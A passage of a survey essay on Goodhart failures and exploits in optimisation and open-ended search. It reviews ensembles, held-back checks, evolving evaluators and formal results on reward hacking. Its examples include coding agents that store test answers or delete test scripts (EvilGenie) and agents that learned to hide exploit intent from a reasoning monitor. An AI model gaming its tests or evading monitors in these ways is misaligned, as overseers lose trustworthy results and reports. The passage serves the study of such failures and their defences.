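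Whether drawing from the top 1% gives up too much value depends on how rare exploits are. If one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, drawing from the top 1% is far better than taking the best of 100,000. If only one in a billion is, the best of 100,000 would be worth about 4.4, and drawing from the top 1% instead would give up roughly 40% of that.

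## Does a better or more cautious evaluator help?

Searching less hard leaves the evaluator's errors in place. A designer can also change the evaluator, by including a measure of its uncertainty or by adding checks on something besides the score.

### Treating the criterion as evidence

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which a machine treats its written criterion as evidence about the intended goal. A designer writes a criterion with certain situations in mind and checks that it leads to good behaviour there, so it is strong evidence about the goal in those situations but very weak evidence in others.

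Their example is a robot that has to cross a map to reach a target. The designer thinks only of dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward for getting there quickly while keeping to the dirt. The robot then meets a map with lava on it. If it takes the reward literally, it finds no penalty for lava and may walk straight through. Inverse reward design works differently:

1. Consider many possible true rewards, each a set of weights on features such as dirt, grass, lava and the target.
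2. For each one, estimate how likely the designer would have been to write the actual reward if this were the true one. The method assumes that designers choose a reward with probability proportional to e^(βV). Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the designer's own maps, and β reflects how carefully the designer chose.
3. Combine these likelihoods with a prior, using Bayes' rule.
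4. Sample some rewards from the result, and take the route whose worst value across the sample is highest.

The designer's maps contained no lava, so every possible weight on lava fits the written reward equally well, and the machine's initial uncertainty about that weight doesn't change.

Step 4 matters as much as the first three. Suppose a direct route takes 6 steps, two of them through lava, and a detour takes 10. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and each lava square adds −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. On average the direct route is worth −6 and the detour −10, so a robot that averages over its uncertainty still walks through the lava. In the worst case the direct route is worth −26, so a cautious robot takes the detour.

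In the simulated maps, cautious robots largely avoided the lava that robots following the stated reward literally crossed. They would also avoid new features that turned out to be good. If lava were worth +10 a square, the detour would give up 24 points. Open-ended exploration is mostly a search for things the designer hadn't considered, so an evaluator that treats every new feature as harmful would reject much of what the search is meant to find. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it has to work out what behaviour many alternative rewards would produce. It can account for uncertainty only about features it represents. An evaluator for Batra's humanoid that recorded only speed and foot contact would have no weight for hips on the ground.

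### Several evaluators in place of one

A way to estimate uncertainty that takes less computation is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. The search can then use their average score or, more cautiously, their lowest. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Coste and colleagues in which such ensembles substantially reduced over-optimisation in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

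The rare-exploit population shows why this can work. Suppose each of three evaluators wrongly gives a 10 to one in 10,000 candidates. Each evaluator is wrong about different candidates, and the other two correctly score those candidates 0. An exploit then has an average score of 3.3 and a lowest score of 0. The best honest candidate out of 100,000 scores about 4.4, so it beats the exploits whether candidates are ranked by their average or their lowest score.

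A candidate that fools all three evaluators still scores 10 under both rules. If one candidate in 100,000 does so, the ensemble only delays the collapse. The winner's worth peaks at several thousand candidates, compared with just below 1,000 for a single evaluator. With 100,000 candidates, the winner is an exploit 63% of the time.

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one, the members differed only in the random seed of their final training on human preferences. In the other, the members also came from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and separate pretraining helped more. Neither eliminated exploits, because some errors appeared in every member, which is unsurprising if the members all learned from the same preference data. Rentschler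 and Roberts found the same limit when they averaged four models' verdicts.

Separate pretraining also takes more compute than the alternatives, and an ensemble of k members has to score everything k times. When errors are just noise, taking the lowest score works less well than averaging. In the earlier example, where error varied as much as true worth, choosing from 1,000 candidates with one evaluator gave a winner worth 2.3. Averaging three independent evaluators raises that to 2.8, but taking the lowest of the three scores raises it to only about 2.6. Taking the lowest score also means that a real discovery can be rejected because a single member wrongly scores it low.

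Using different kinds of evaluator may be a better way to avoid shared errors. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored the same texts in several ways. Texts with invented authorities and similar tricks averaged 0.96 on a checklist of requirements, 0.71 on a general quality scale, and 0.42 from a scorer that deducted points for flaws. Incomplete texts scored lower on the checklist, at 0.72. There were only 20 texts of each type, and scores may not be comparable across scales, but the scorers clearly had different weaknesses.

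### Treating extreme solutions as overfitting

A model overfits when it matches its training data in a way that fails on new data. Developers catch this by holding back some data and testing the finished model on it. A forum post, *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, applies this idea to goals. The designer describes the desired outcome in more ways than should be necessary, gives the optimiser some of these descriptions, and uses the others to check the optimiser's plan.

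For example, the optimiser might receive the request "in five minutes, there is hot coffee on the desk". The held-back list could include no loud noises, normal energy use and no change in the number of people in the house. A plan that meets these conditions without having been optimised for them is a good sign. If the plan fails to meet them, something is wrong with the request, and the machine should stop.

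One commenter mentions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, when asked to collect wood in Minecraft, took it from somebody's house. A held-back requirement that buildings stay intact might have caught this.

The post acknowledges weaknesses in the proposal. A designer who keeps rewording the request until the plan passes is in effect training on the held-back list. If each exploit has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 independent exploits passes is over 99%. A planner that knows about the check is a bigger problem, since it will look for ways to evade the check.

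For such a planner, the post suggests a conditional goal: pursue the request if it is correctly specified, and otherwise shut down. The machine would have to treat whether the request is correctly specified as a fixed fact to discover, like a past event. It should then have no more reason to rig the check than a patient has to fake a medical test. A commenter doubted this, arguing that a machine that prefers one result may well try to influence it. As a fallback, the post makes shutting down more rewarding than pursuing the request, so that any rigging would end in shutdown. The post reports no experiments.

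An evolutionary search can't plan around the check, but it will still adapt to it if the result affects which candidates survive. Stopping at the first exploit would also lose most of the run. In the rare-exploit population, the first exploit appears after about 10,000 candidates on average, 1% of the way through a run of a million.

Another commenter objected that a clever unexpected solution and an exploit have the same structure, so a check that blocks one will block the other. The post replied that an exploit depends on a difference between the written and the intended goal, which extra information about the intended goal can reveal. They ended up largely agreeing. Holding back further statements of what the designer actually wants does no harm. But the coffee list also required using the kitchen kettle, which is a guess about the method, and a check based on such guesses rejects better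 methods along with worse ones.

### Hidden tests, model judges and edit detection

Programming is convenient for comparing such checks because a person can usually read the program and see what it does. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a file for its solution, the test cases and the script that ran them, and it could read and edit everything. The researchers had secretly removed 30% of the test cases, up to ten. The main comparison used OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, all with models from 2025.

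Afterwards, Gabor and colleagues ran the hidden tests, looked for changes to the test files, and asked language models to judge the submitted programs. A person then reviewed whatever any of these methods flagged.

**Hidden tests.** Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were exploits, such as programs that stored the answers to the visible tests. Three used shortcuts that work only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, so nearly 30% of the programs flagged by the hidden tests were false alarms.

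Claude Code also wrote three shortcut programs that passed every test, so the hidden tests missed as many shortcuts as they caught. The hidden tests were a random sample of the original ones, so they had the same gaps. A shortcut that fails on one test case in twenty will pass ten hidden tests about 60% of the time.

**Edit detection.** All of these alarms came from Gemini. It deleted the test script in five or six runs (the paper gives both figures), apparently to tidy up after passing, and altered the script in another. The programs it submitted in these runs were correct, so edit detection found no case where tampering had made a bad program look good. The check takes almost no resources to run, but it can't detect stored answers, since storing them doesn't change the test files.

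Gabor and colleagues gave model judges the problem and the submitted program, and measured their errors on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, which included 12 confirmed exploits. GPT-5 missed two of the 12 and wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest programs. The much older GPT-3.5 missed half of the exploits. Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case, and it missed no exploits on the 145 problems with sound tests.

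That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the reported percentages imply only four exploits on those problems. A judge that misses a third of all exploits would still catch all four about 20% of the time. Gabor and colleagues also counted unflagged programs as honest after checking only some of them, so the figures would leave out any exploit that every method missed. They note that another study found model judges much less reliable on the larger software projects in SWE-bench than on contest problems.

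A judge that misses one exploit in six reduces the rate of exploits in the rare-exploit population from one in 10,000 to one in 60,000. An archive of 1,000 cells with 1,000 candidates each would then end up with about 17 exploits instead of 95. This estimate assumes that candidates are independent. But in a search that breeds from its archive, the exploits that the judge misses become parents, and it will probably miss their offspring for the same reason.

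Hidden tests are usually cheaper than model judges, and a candidate can't pass them by including text addressed to the judge. Gabor and colleagues suggest using them as a first filter in large studies, although this would let through shortcuts that pass every test.

Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex stored answers in four of these nine, compared with one of the other 145. An agent that can't pass honestly has much more reason to cheat, so correcting the tests may prevent more exploits than adding another detector.

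### A reviewer that decides who may reproduce

In an evolutionary search, catching an exploit early matters as much as identifying it accurately, because an exploit does most of its damage as a parent of later programs. The reviewing agent in Vesper, the circle-packing system, inspects each program after scoring and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. It rejected between 8% and 17% of the stronger model's programs. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often it rejected legitimate programs or missed exploits.

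They do report figures that show the reviewer's drawbacks. Every run had a limit of 40 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. With the stronger model, the reviewer reduced the number of programs by about a quarter, from 452 to 338 in one set-up and from 742 to 568 in the other. With the weaker model, where the reviewer rejected nothing, the best scores were lower with it (2.627 and 2.612) than without it (2.636 in both cases). Each figure is the best of only two runs, so the differences may be partly chance.

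A much simpler check would have caught the worst exploits. To report valid results for the runs without a reviewer, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded all scores above 3, which no real arrangement of the circles can reach. Applying this rule during the search would have kept the program that scored over ten billion from becoming a parent, with no real drawback. The reviewer is useful mainly for catching exploits with plausible scores.

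Barring suspected exploits also selects for exploits that the reviewer doesn't recognise, as happened with the filter for Wilke's digital organisms.

### Limiting what a candidate can change

An evaluator does not need to detect exploits that a candidate cannot carry out. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used evolutionary search with language models on ten problems in computer systems research, such as scheduling jobs and moving data between clouds. The model could rewrite the whole program file in some runs but edit only a marked part in others. They report that full rewrites made exploits more frequent and harder to spot.

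One task was to place language models on graphics processors as cheaply as possible without exceeding the processors' memory. When full rewrites were allowed, one generated program left out the variable that held the memory limit. Looking up the limit then caused an error, but the new code caught the error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. In a task about copying data to several clouds, the model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses a route. Instead, it rewrote the program so that it never sent some of the data, which cut the measured cost by 90%. The researchers could have put both the memory limit and the sending code outside the part marked for editing.

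Other exploits need no access to protected code. Large "mixture-of-experts" language models divide their work among many sub-networks, called experts, and one task was to spread this load evenly across processors. A program achieved excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts a weight of zero. The program was supposed to choose how to allocate experts, so restricting edits would probably not have helped. Cheng and colleagues fixed the criterion by requiring at least one copy of every expert. The fixes to the puzzle archive ACES and the robot-grasping experiment likewise changed the information available to the evaluator, after someone had noticed the exploit.

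Restricting edits takes little compute, but it limits variety because the search can't find a better program that is organised differently. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with restricted edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more structural variety, after removing any code that doesn't need to evolve. The evidence consists of examples without exploit rates, so it is hard to say how much the restriction helps.

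They also found that an evaluator's feedback can be too detailed. In a job-scheduling task, feedback on overall cost alone led to savings of 7.7%. Adding details of the five worst cases raised the savings to 13.0%, but a full breakdown of every case lowered them to 10.2%, which they attribute to overfitting. Programs developed with test cases that all followed one pattern also did worse on unfamiliar workloads. They recommend varied test cases, a separate validation set, and a penalty for long programs to discourage storing answers for particular tests.

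### Evaluators that change with the search

All these checks stay fixed while the search adapts. EvoRS instead revises the evaluator during training. Li and colleagues used it to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on writing and role-play, where there are no correct answers to check against. A larger model scored the outputs by a set of criteria. After every five training steps, the system did the following:

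1. A third model, the designer, read recent outputs and the scores behind them, and looked for a weakness in the evaluator.
2. It proposed several changes. These could affect the criteria, the way of scoring them, or the rule for combining the scores.
3. The system rescored the same recent outputs with the current evaluator and with each proposed version.
4. It adopted the version that best corrected the faulty scores while preserving the others, or kept the current evaluator if none was better.

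Being able to change the scoring method matters because adding criteria may not be enough. If a text contains made-up statistics, adding "claims should have support" to a list of criteria may lower the text's average score only slightly, whereas a separate penalty can outweigh its scores on all the other criteria.

The table shows the share of outputs with known exploit patterns, and the average quality score from three other language models.

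| Evaluator used in training | Writing: exploits | Writing: quality | Role-play: exploits | Role-play: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 54.9 | 6.1% | 60.9 |
| Fixed criteria for the whole task | 13.8% | 56.3 | 7.4% | 59.9 |
| Fixed criteria for each request | 14.7% | 56.5 | 8.5% | 60.0 |
| Criteria added during training | 11.0% | 56.2 | 9.6% | 59.6 |
| Criteria from comparing answers | 10.1% | 56.4 | 8.8% | 58.6 |
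| EvoRS | 6.5% | 57.0 | 5.3% | 65.7 |

Training against the other four evaluators increased exploits in both tasks and lowered quality in role-play. With EvoRS, exploits fell slightly below the starting level and quality rose, though the gain in writing is small. Li and colleagues chose the exploit patterns before comparing the methods and hid them from the designer, so the evaluator wasn't simply built to pass this audit. But the audit counts only patterns that someone had thought of, and the quality scores come from language models, which could share the evaluator's weaknesses.

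Li and colleagues also trained a model from the beginning with the final evaluator that EvoRS had produced. The model's quality scores were only 56.3 for writing and 60.6 for role-play, so the final evaluator was not generally better. A likely reason is that its revisions responded to one model's faults at particular stages, and a new model exploited it in other ways. If so, a designer can't simply reuse the revised evaluator, and each run needs its own diagnosis and rescoring, which Li and colleagues acknowledge adds to the cost of training.

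Revising the evaluator also addresses a problem unrelated to exploits, which is that a fixed evaluator may stop distinguishing between a model's outputs as the model improves. With one of the fixed evaluators, checklists gave every answer the same score for 19% of requests at first and for 53% after 120 training steps. An open-ended search would presumably face this problem too, since it is meant to continue long after its first criterion becomes easy to satisfy.

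### When the generator and evaluator share an error

A changing evaluator can also drift with the search, and Wang and colleagues warn that the two may come to share blind spots. If an evaluator learns from its own verdicts, for instance, an exploit it accepts becomes another example of good work, and the next version is more likely to accept it. Both models then appear to be improving, and the error can't be detected from inside the loop.

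Wang and colleagues cite URPO, a method that trains one model both to produce answers and to judge them. The model's own judgements often weren't enough to produce a reliable evaluator, and the method still needed human preference data. Wolf and colleagues, whom they also cite, found that repeatedly retraining the reward model reduced over-optimisation, but only with certain ways of updating it and carrying over data.

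An evaluator can also become a target when its warnings are used in training. Baker and colleagues (2025), whom Wang and colleagues discuss, had a language model read the written reasoning of coding agents, and it detected exploits better than a monitor that saw only the agents' actions. When the researchers penalised agents for reasoning that the monitor flagged, some agents learned to keep exploiting the tests without stating their intentions in their reasoning. The same risk applies to Vesper's reviewer, though no experiment on Vesper has tested for it.

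One response is to train the evaluator as an opponent, using the generator's current exploits. Wang and colleagues describe this as a way to keep repairing blind spots, and one such method, APO, doesn't need new human labels in every round. But this training can only correct errors that some signal reveals. If both models treat an invented source as real, competition between them won't correct the error.

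Some judgements therefore have to come from outside the loop, such as from experiments, people's opinions or, in mathematics, formal proofs. Rentschler and Roberts, for example, gave their evaluator known answers for a tenth of the problems. When such judgements take a lot of time or money, it matters which entries the designer checks. In the earlier archive of 1,000 cells with 95 exploits, ten randomly chosen entries would include at least one exploit about 63% of the time, whereas the ten highest-scoring entries would all be exploits. Checking the highest-scoring entries first works less well once an evaluator has learned to reject implausibly high scores, because the remaining exploits then score about the same as good work.

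## What separates an exploit from a discovery?

Inspecting the top of an archive helps only if the inspector can recognise an exploit, and a real discovery can look just as strange. In 2016, in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board. Players learn to make shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that some players suspected the operator had made a mistake. His colleague Marc Lanctot remembers an hour or two of uncertainty about where the game was heading. AlphaGo won, and according to Silver the move is now part of Go knowledge.

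Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report an equally surprising result from an evolutionary search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The target was 25,000 cycles per second (25 kHz). Engineers normally set the timing of such a circuit with a capacitor. Layzell wanted to do without one, so he gave the search ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. A computer set up each candidate as a real circuit, sampled its output 20 times over 2 milliseconds, and gave it the score

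a + k · (fₘᵢₙ/fₘₐₓ) · (F − |F − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output, f its average frequency, F the target frequency, fₘᵢₙ and fₘₐₓ the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample, and k a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last factor rewards a frequency near the target. Transistors rarely begin to oscillate by chance, so Layzell included the strength a to give early candidates some credit for any signal, even noise.

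Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But an oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits had weak outputs whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They had apparently amplified radio waves from nearby computers, which were steady enough during the 2-millisecond test for the circuits to score well. The search had produced a radio receiver that used tracks on the circuit board as its aerial.

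### Whether the designer endorses it

Move 37 easily passes the test of whether people still approve of a result once they understand it. Dharna and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that human players had improved by learning from such moves.

The radio is harder to judge. It was useless as an oscillator because it depended on emissions from nearby computers, but Bird and Layzell welcomed it as a new kind of sensor. They argue that a simulation could hardly produce one, because the experimenter must specify in advance what a simulated sensor can respond to. They knew of only one earlier device that had built its sensors in a comparable way, an electrochemical "ear" that the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

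This endorsement came with a change of goal, from an oscillator to a sensor, and under the original goal the radio is an exploit. Researchers are free to change their goals, but allowing them to do so after seeing the result makes the test lenient, because they will find a use for many exploits.

People can also understand a result, agree that it works, and still not want it. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other. It played Germany, traditionally a land power, with a fleet that was almost useless for defence, and did very well. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that copying this would probably improve his average results. He still won't do it, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. The program maximises its average result, while Zijlstra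 also cares about consistency.

### Whether it passes an independent check

The oscilloscope exposed the radio because it measured a property of the signal that the search had not selected for. Agents trained in a simulation can be checked in a similar way, by running them in the real environment. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting and even extinguished fireballs that had begun to form. Such a strategy fails in the real game, even though it looks good in the imitation.

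In Go, the result of the game checks the program's own estimate of a move, but only roughly, since a strong program can win despite a weak move. Human players' later adoption of AlphaGo's ideas is therefore better evidence.

For an independent check, somebody must also decide which conditions may vary. Layzell's ten successful oscillators did oscillate, but replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a circuit evolved by Adrian Thompson that worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on the quirks of one particular chip. These circuits fail as factory designs, but they pass if the aim was to show that a circuit can do the job without the usual parts.

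At least the designer can settle this before the search begins, which is harder to do with endorsement.

### Whether it breaks an unstated constraint

Some constraints go unstated because no person would think of breaking them. The fusion controller that strained its coils broke one such constraint. In a 2020 experiment by Baker and colleagues, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders learned to block doorways with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over walls with ramps, as the researchers had hoped they would find inventive strategies. But in an early version without boundaries, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. Later, the seekers stood on boxes and "surfed" them across the playground, because the simulator let agents move themselves without touching the ground. All of these strategies earned reward.

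But breaking an unwritten rule can't be enough to make something an exploit, since Move 37 broke one that every Go player learns. The rule's purpose seems to matter. The advice about shoulder hits existed only to help people win, so it no longer applied once a better way of winning turned up. The rule against wearing out a fusion machine protects the machine, which people want in addition to a stable plasma.

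By this standard, box surfing was an exploit because the researchers wanted strategies a person might use. The hip-gliding humanoid is still debatable because it depends on whether Batra's team wanted ways of walking or any way of moving along the ground.

Move 37 is a clear case of discovery partly because the rules of Go are complete. They define every legal move and what counts as winning, so a legal winning move can't violate an unwritten requirement. Open-ended exploration rarely has such complete rules.

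### Incentives that are indirect by design

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that the gap between the goal and the criterion is wider in open-ended search than elsewhere, and that some of that gap may be desirable.

- The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter hopes to get, including that it does no harm. It corresponds to the intended goal.
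- The *explicit incentives* are what the search actually rewards, and so correspond to the criterion.
- *Agent incentives* are what the products of the search pursue themselves, if they are agents that can learn.

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive closely matches the ideal objective. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is more often a guess about which conditions will produce something good, along with many other things. An experimenter who hopes to evolve intelligence might reward only survival and reproduction, because that is how human intelligence arose. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to regulating an economy or allocating research funds, where nobody specifies what will be produced. This indirectness makes the search harder to control, and its agents can also develop goals that differ from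 what the search rewards.

Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is human evolution, which they analyse as if its ideal objective had been beneficial intelligence. People want food and sex because those desires once served survival and reproduction. In rich countries, obesity now contributes to more deaths than starvation does, and people use birth control to have sex without reproducing. But people can also use reason to question their desires, and they pursue love, justice and intellectual life. A society that sought only to maximise reproduction would discard much of this as inefficient. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that "nearly everything of moral worth" comes from humanity going beyond what evolution rewarded.

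AI safety researchers usually aim for a system whose incentives match a carefully specified objective. The standard worry is a superintelligent machine that turns the planet into paperclips because that is its objective, even though it understands how trivial the objective is. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that such a machine seems possible, but add that in open-ended search, one may want the agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them.

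The evolutionary example is weaker than it looks, because evolution also shaped the values of the people who approve of the outcome. If reproduction was the goal, birth control is a clear exploit. The example shows that a departure from the criterion can be good by somebody's standards, but it gives little reason to expect the next departure to be good by ours.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know how to combine creativity with control. They imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, which may also spread knowledge of new weapons. In the other, a central agency controls research and restricts what scientists tell each other, which probably cripples progress. Their evidence from nature is also mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, but the cane toads people released in Australia did great ecological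 damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

One proposal would make the question measurable. Researchers would give MAP-Elites a list of wanted cells and a list of forbidden ones, then test whether it can fill the wanted cells with good solutions without ever finding a high-scoring solution for a forbidden one.

### What the later position papers add

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, try to derive unpredictability from the definition of open-endedness. They start from Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition, under which every artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. If a larger prediction error means that the observer gave the artifact a lower probability, then every artifact is also eventually followed by a less expected one. Sheth and colleagues infer that nobody can reliably foresee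 whether the artifacts will be safe.

The last step doesn't follow from the definition, because we can know a good deal about the next artifact's risks without being able to predict it exactly. The machine that makes ever taller vases meets both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions, yet anyone can predict that it will go on making vases. The argument is more convincing for systems that make scientific discoveries, whose results could include a dangerous virus.

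More practically, they add that a safety test goes out of date as the system changes, and that components that are safe separately may cause harm together. They also propose an "impossible triangle" in which a system can't have speed, novelty and safety all at once. This is plausible if safety requires slow checking by people, but they give no proof or measurements.

*Position*, a 2026 paper on open-ended agents, extends the concern to agents that modify themselves. It argues that existing safety frameworks probably won't be enough, and that researchers should address the risks before anyone deploys such agents at scale.

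### What caution gives up

Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a fixed distance of familiar behaviour as one safeguard. They admit that constraints exclude part of the space, but point out that the search can still explore the rest. However, the excluded part may be what justified the search. For example, a limit on distance from human play might well have ruled out Move 37.

Suppose a search yields 10,000 ordinary candidates, the best of which is worth about 3.9, and two unfamiliar ones that both score 10. One is an exploit worth 0, and the other is a discovery worth 10. A rule based only on score and familiarity can't tell them apart. If it rejects both, the designer gets about 3.9, while picking one of the two at random yields 5 on average. Rejecting both is better only if the exploit is harmful enough to be worth less than about −2.2, or if discoveries make up less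 than about 39% of such candidates.

If one in ten unfamiliar candidates is a real discovery, independently checking all ten recovers a discovery worth 10, so setting them aside for inspection can be far better than rejecting them. In practice, discoveries may well be much rarer than that. Candidates shouldn't become parents until they have been checked. If merely testing a candidate could be catastrophic, this approach doesn't help, and the case for the cautious rule of rejecting it is much stronger.

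### Mathematics and the proof checker

Checks are unusually good in mathematics. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, for example, an automatic scorer measures the mathematical object that each evolved program constructs. Google DeepMind used FunSearch to search for large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line. Each point is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Any two points determine exactly one third point that would complete a line, so checking a set of 500 points means looking up the third point for each of its 124,750 pairs. If none of these third points is in the set, the set is valid, however strange the program that produced it.

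The score can still be wrong if a program interferes with the scorer, as happened with FunSearch's stored answer. But a separate program can quickly repeat the check. Finding a valid set also doesn't prove that no larger one exists.

That kind of claim needs a proof, and a proof checker such as Lean can mechanically verify that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. If the checker is sound, a proof that passes establishes the formal statement, even if the proof is too long or ugly for anyone to read. The formal statement may still differ from the one people had in mind.

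The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Somebody might formalise it as "for every N there are different primes p and q, both above N, with p − q ≤ 2". A human reader assumes that p is the larger prime, but the statement doesn't require this. If q is larger, p − q is negative (or zero in Lean's natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero), so the statement follows at once from there being infinitely many primes. A proof checker would rightly accept this proof, even though it has no bearing on twin primes.

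Such slips matter more when a system searches through many problems. Suppose it attempts 1,000 formalised open problems, of which 20 contain a slip that makes them easy. If it proves all 20 and 0.5% of the other 980, or about 5, then about 80% of its proofs are of the wrong statement. A mathematician can catch these slips by reading the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

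A checked proof also doesn't show whether the theorem is new or worth proving, or whether the surrounding text claims more than the formal statement does. Gangloff's results suggest that a language model is much less reliable at judging whether a result is interesting than a proof checker is at determining whether a proof is valid.

### Whether there is one goal to miss

We can compare a formal statement with the intended theorem only if there is an intended theorem. Mathematicians usually have one, but in other searches the designer's goal may be less definite. Some writers on AI alignment object that Goodhart's law, as people usually apply it to human values, assumes that a person has a single true goal that the criterion fails to capture.

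They argue that working out what somebody wants always requires choosing which actions to count as mistakes, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend their wishes to situations they have never faced. Different reasonable choices lead to different versions of V, and nothing in the person's brain marks one of them as correct.

In many of the documented failures, the designer was simply wrong about what the search would do, and every sensible reading of the designer's wishes rejects the result. Cases are harder when the readings agree about ordinary outcomes but disagree about extreme ones. A strong search tends to reach those extremes, where an outcome that is superb on one reading is often bad on another. A Goodhart failure can then be understood as a conflict between several inferred goals, without needing a true goal to compare them with. The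 practical advice is to favour outcomes that do well on many readings, to respect people's wishes about how others interpret them, and to be wary of situations in which the readings disagree.

One objection is that a goal may exist even if it is hard to infer. Giving up V doesn't remove the danger either, since by the usual argument criteria fail even in the favourable case where a true goal exists.

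Like other forms of caution, avoiding outcomes that succeed on one reading of the goal but fail on another can make exploration miss discoveries. On one reading, Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, and on another, he wanted to find out what evolution can do with real hardware. The radio fails on the first reading and succeeds on the second, so a search that followed this advice would have discarded it.

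## Is this failure unavoidable?

People who call this failure unavoidable may mean that some exploit exists, that the search will find it, or that the result will be severe. They often argue for one of these claims and conclude another. In the population with one exploit in 10,000, a worthless exploit exists, but a search through 100 candidates has a 99% chance of missing it. Batra's humanoid search found an exploit, the hip glide, but it did no harm.

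### Whether an exploit exists

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can never mislead. They compare policies by their expected total reward J. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

A proxy is *unhackable* if switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is trivially unhackable, as is one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

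Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. Leaving rooms out is safe here only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than the least valuable room included.

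Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true measure, while one that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true measure.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general in environments with finitely many states and actions. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy along with every small change to that policy's action probabilities. Then a proxy is unhackable only if it is trivial or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore has one direction of steepest increase, and if two such directions differ, some small change raises one reward and lowers the other.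 Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets contain open sets too.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy is always neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. They gradually change the true reward into one that reverses the order of two policies. Just before the order reverses, the two must tie, and a proxy that disagrees with the true reward only about ties is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. On a line, a reward can only increase in one direction, increase in the other or stay constant, so a nontrivial proxy must either fully agree with the true reward or fully reverse it.

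This result offers a designer little reassurance, even though an archive is finite. The proof starts from the true reward, so the designer would need to know how that reward ranks the archive's entries before the search had produced them.

A designer can also settle for a weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict" and proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable for a set of just two policies, the best one according to the proxy and a reference policy. This rules out the case where optimising the proxy appears to improve on the reference policy but actually does worse. The proxy may still rank any number of other pairs of policies in the wrong order.

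A correct reward isn't enough to prevent Goodhart failures if the search runs in an inaccurate simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that when the set of policies contains an open set, the simulator and reality rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they agree on every comparison or one of them gives all policies the same value. Even with a finite set of policies, there is no general guarantee of avoiding such reversals.

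The paper also gives a more useful result that ignores small disagreements. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ (in total variation distance). Simulator and reality then never disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions, as long as the agent plans no further ahead than

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

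steps. With ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps if the simulator's error is 1%, and 101 steps if the error is 0.01%. So a simulator a hundred times as accurate allows planning about nine times as far ahead.

### Whether the search finds it

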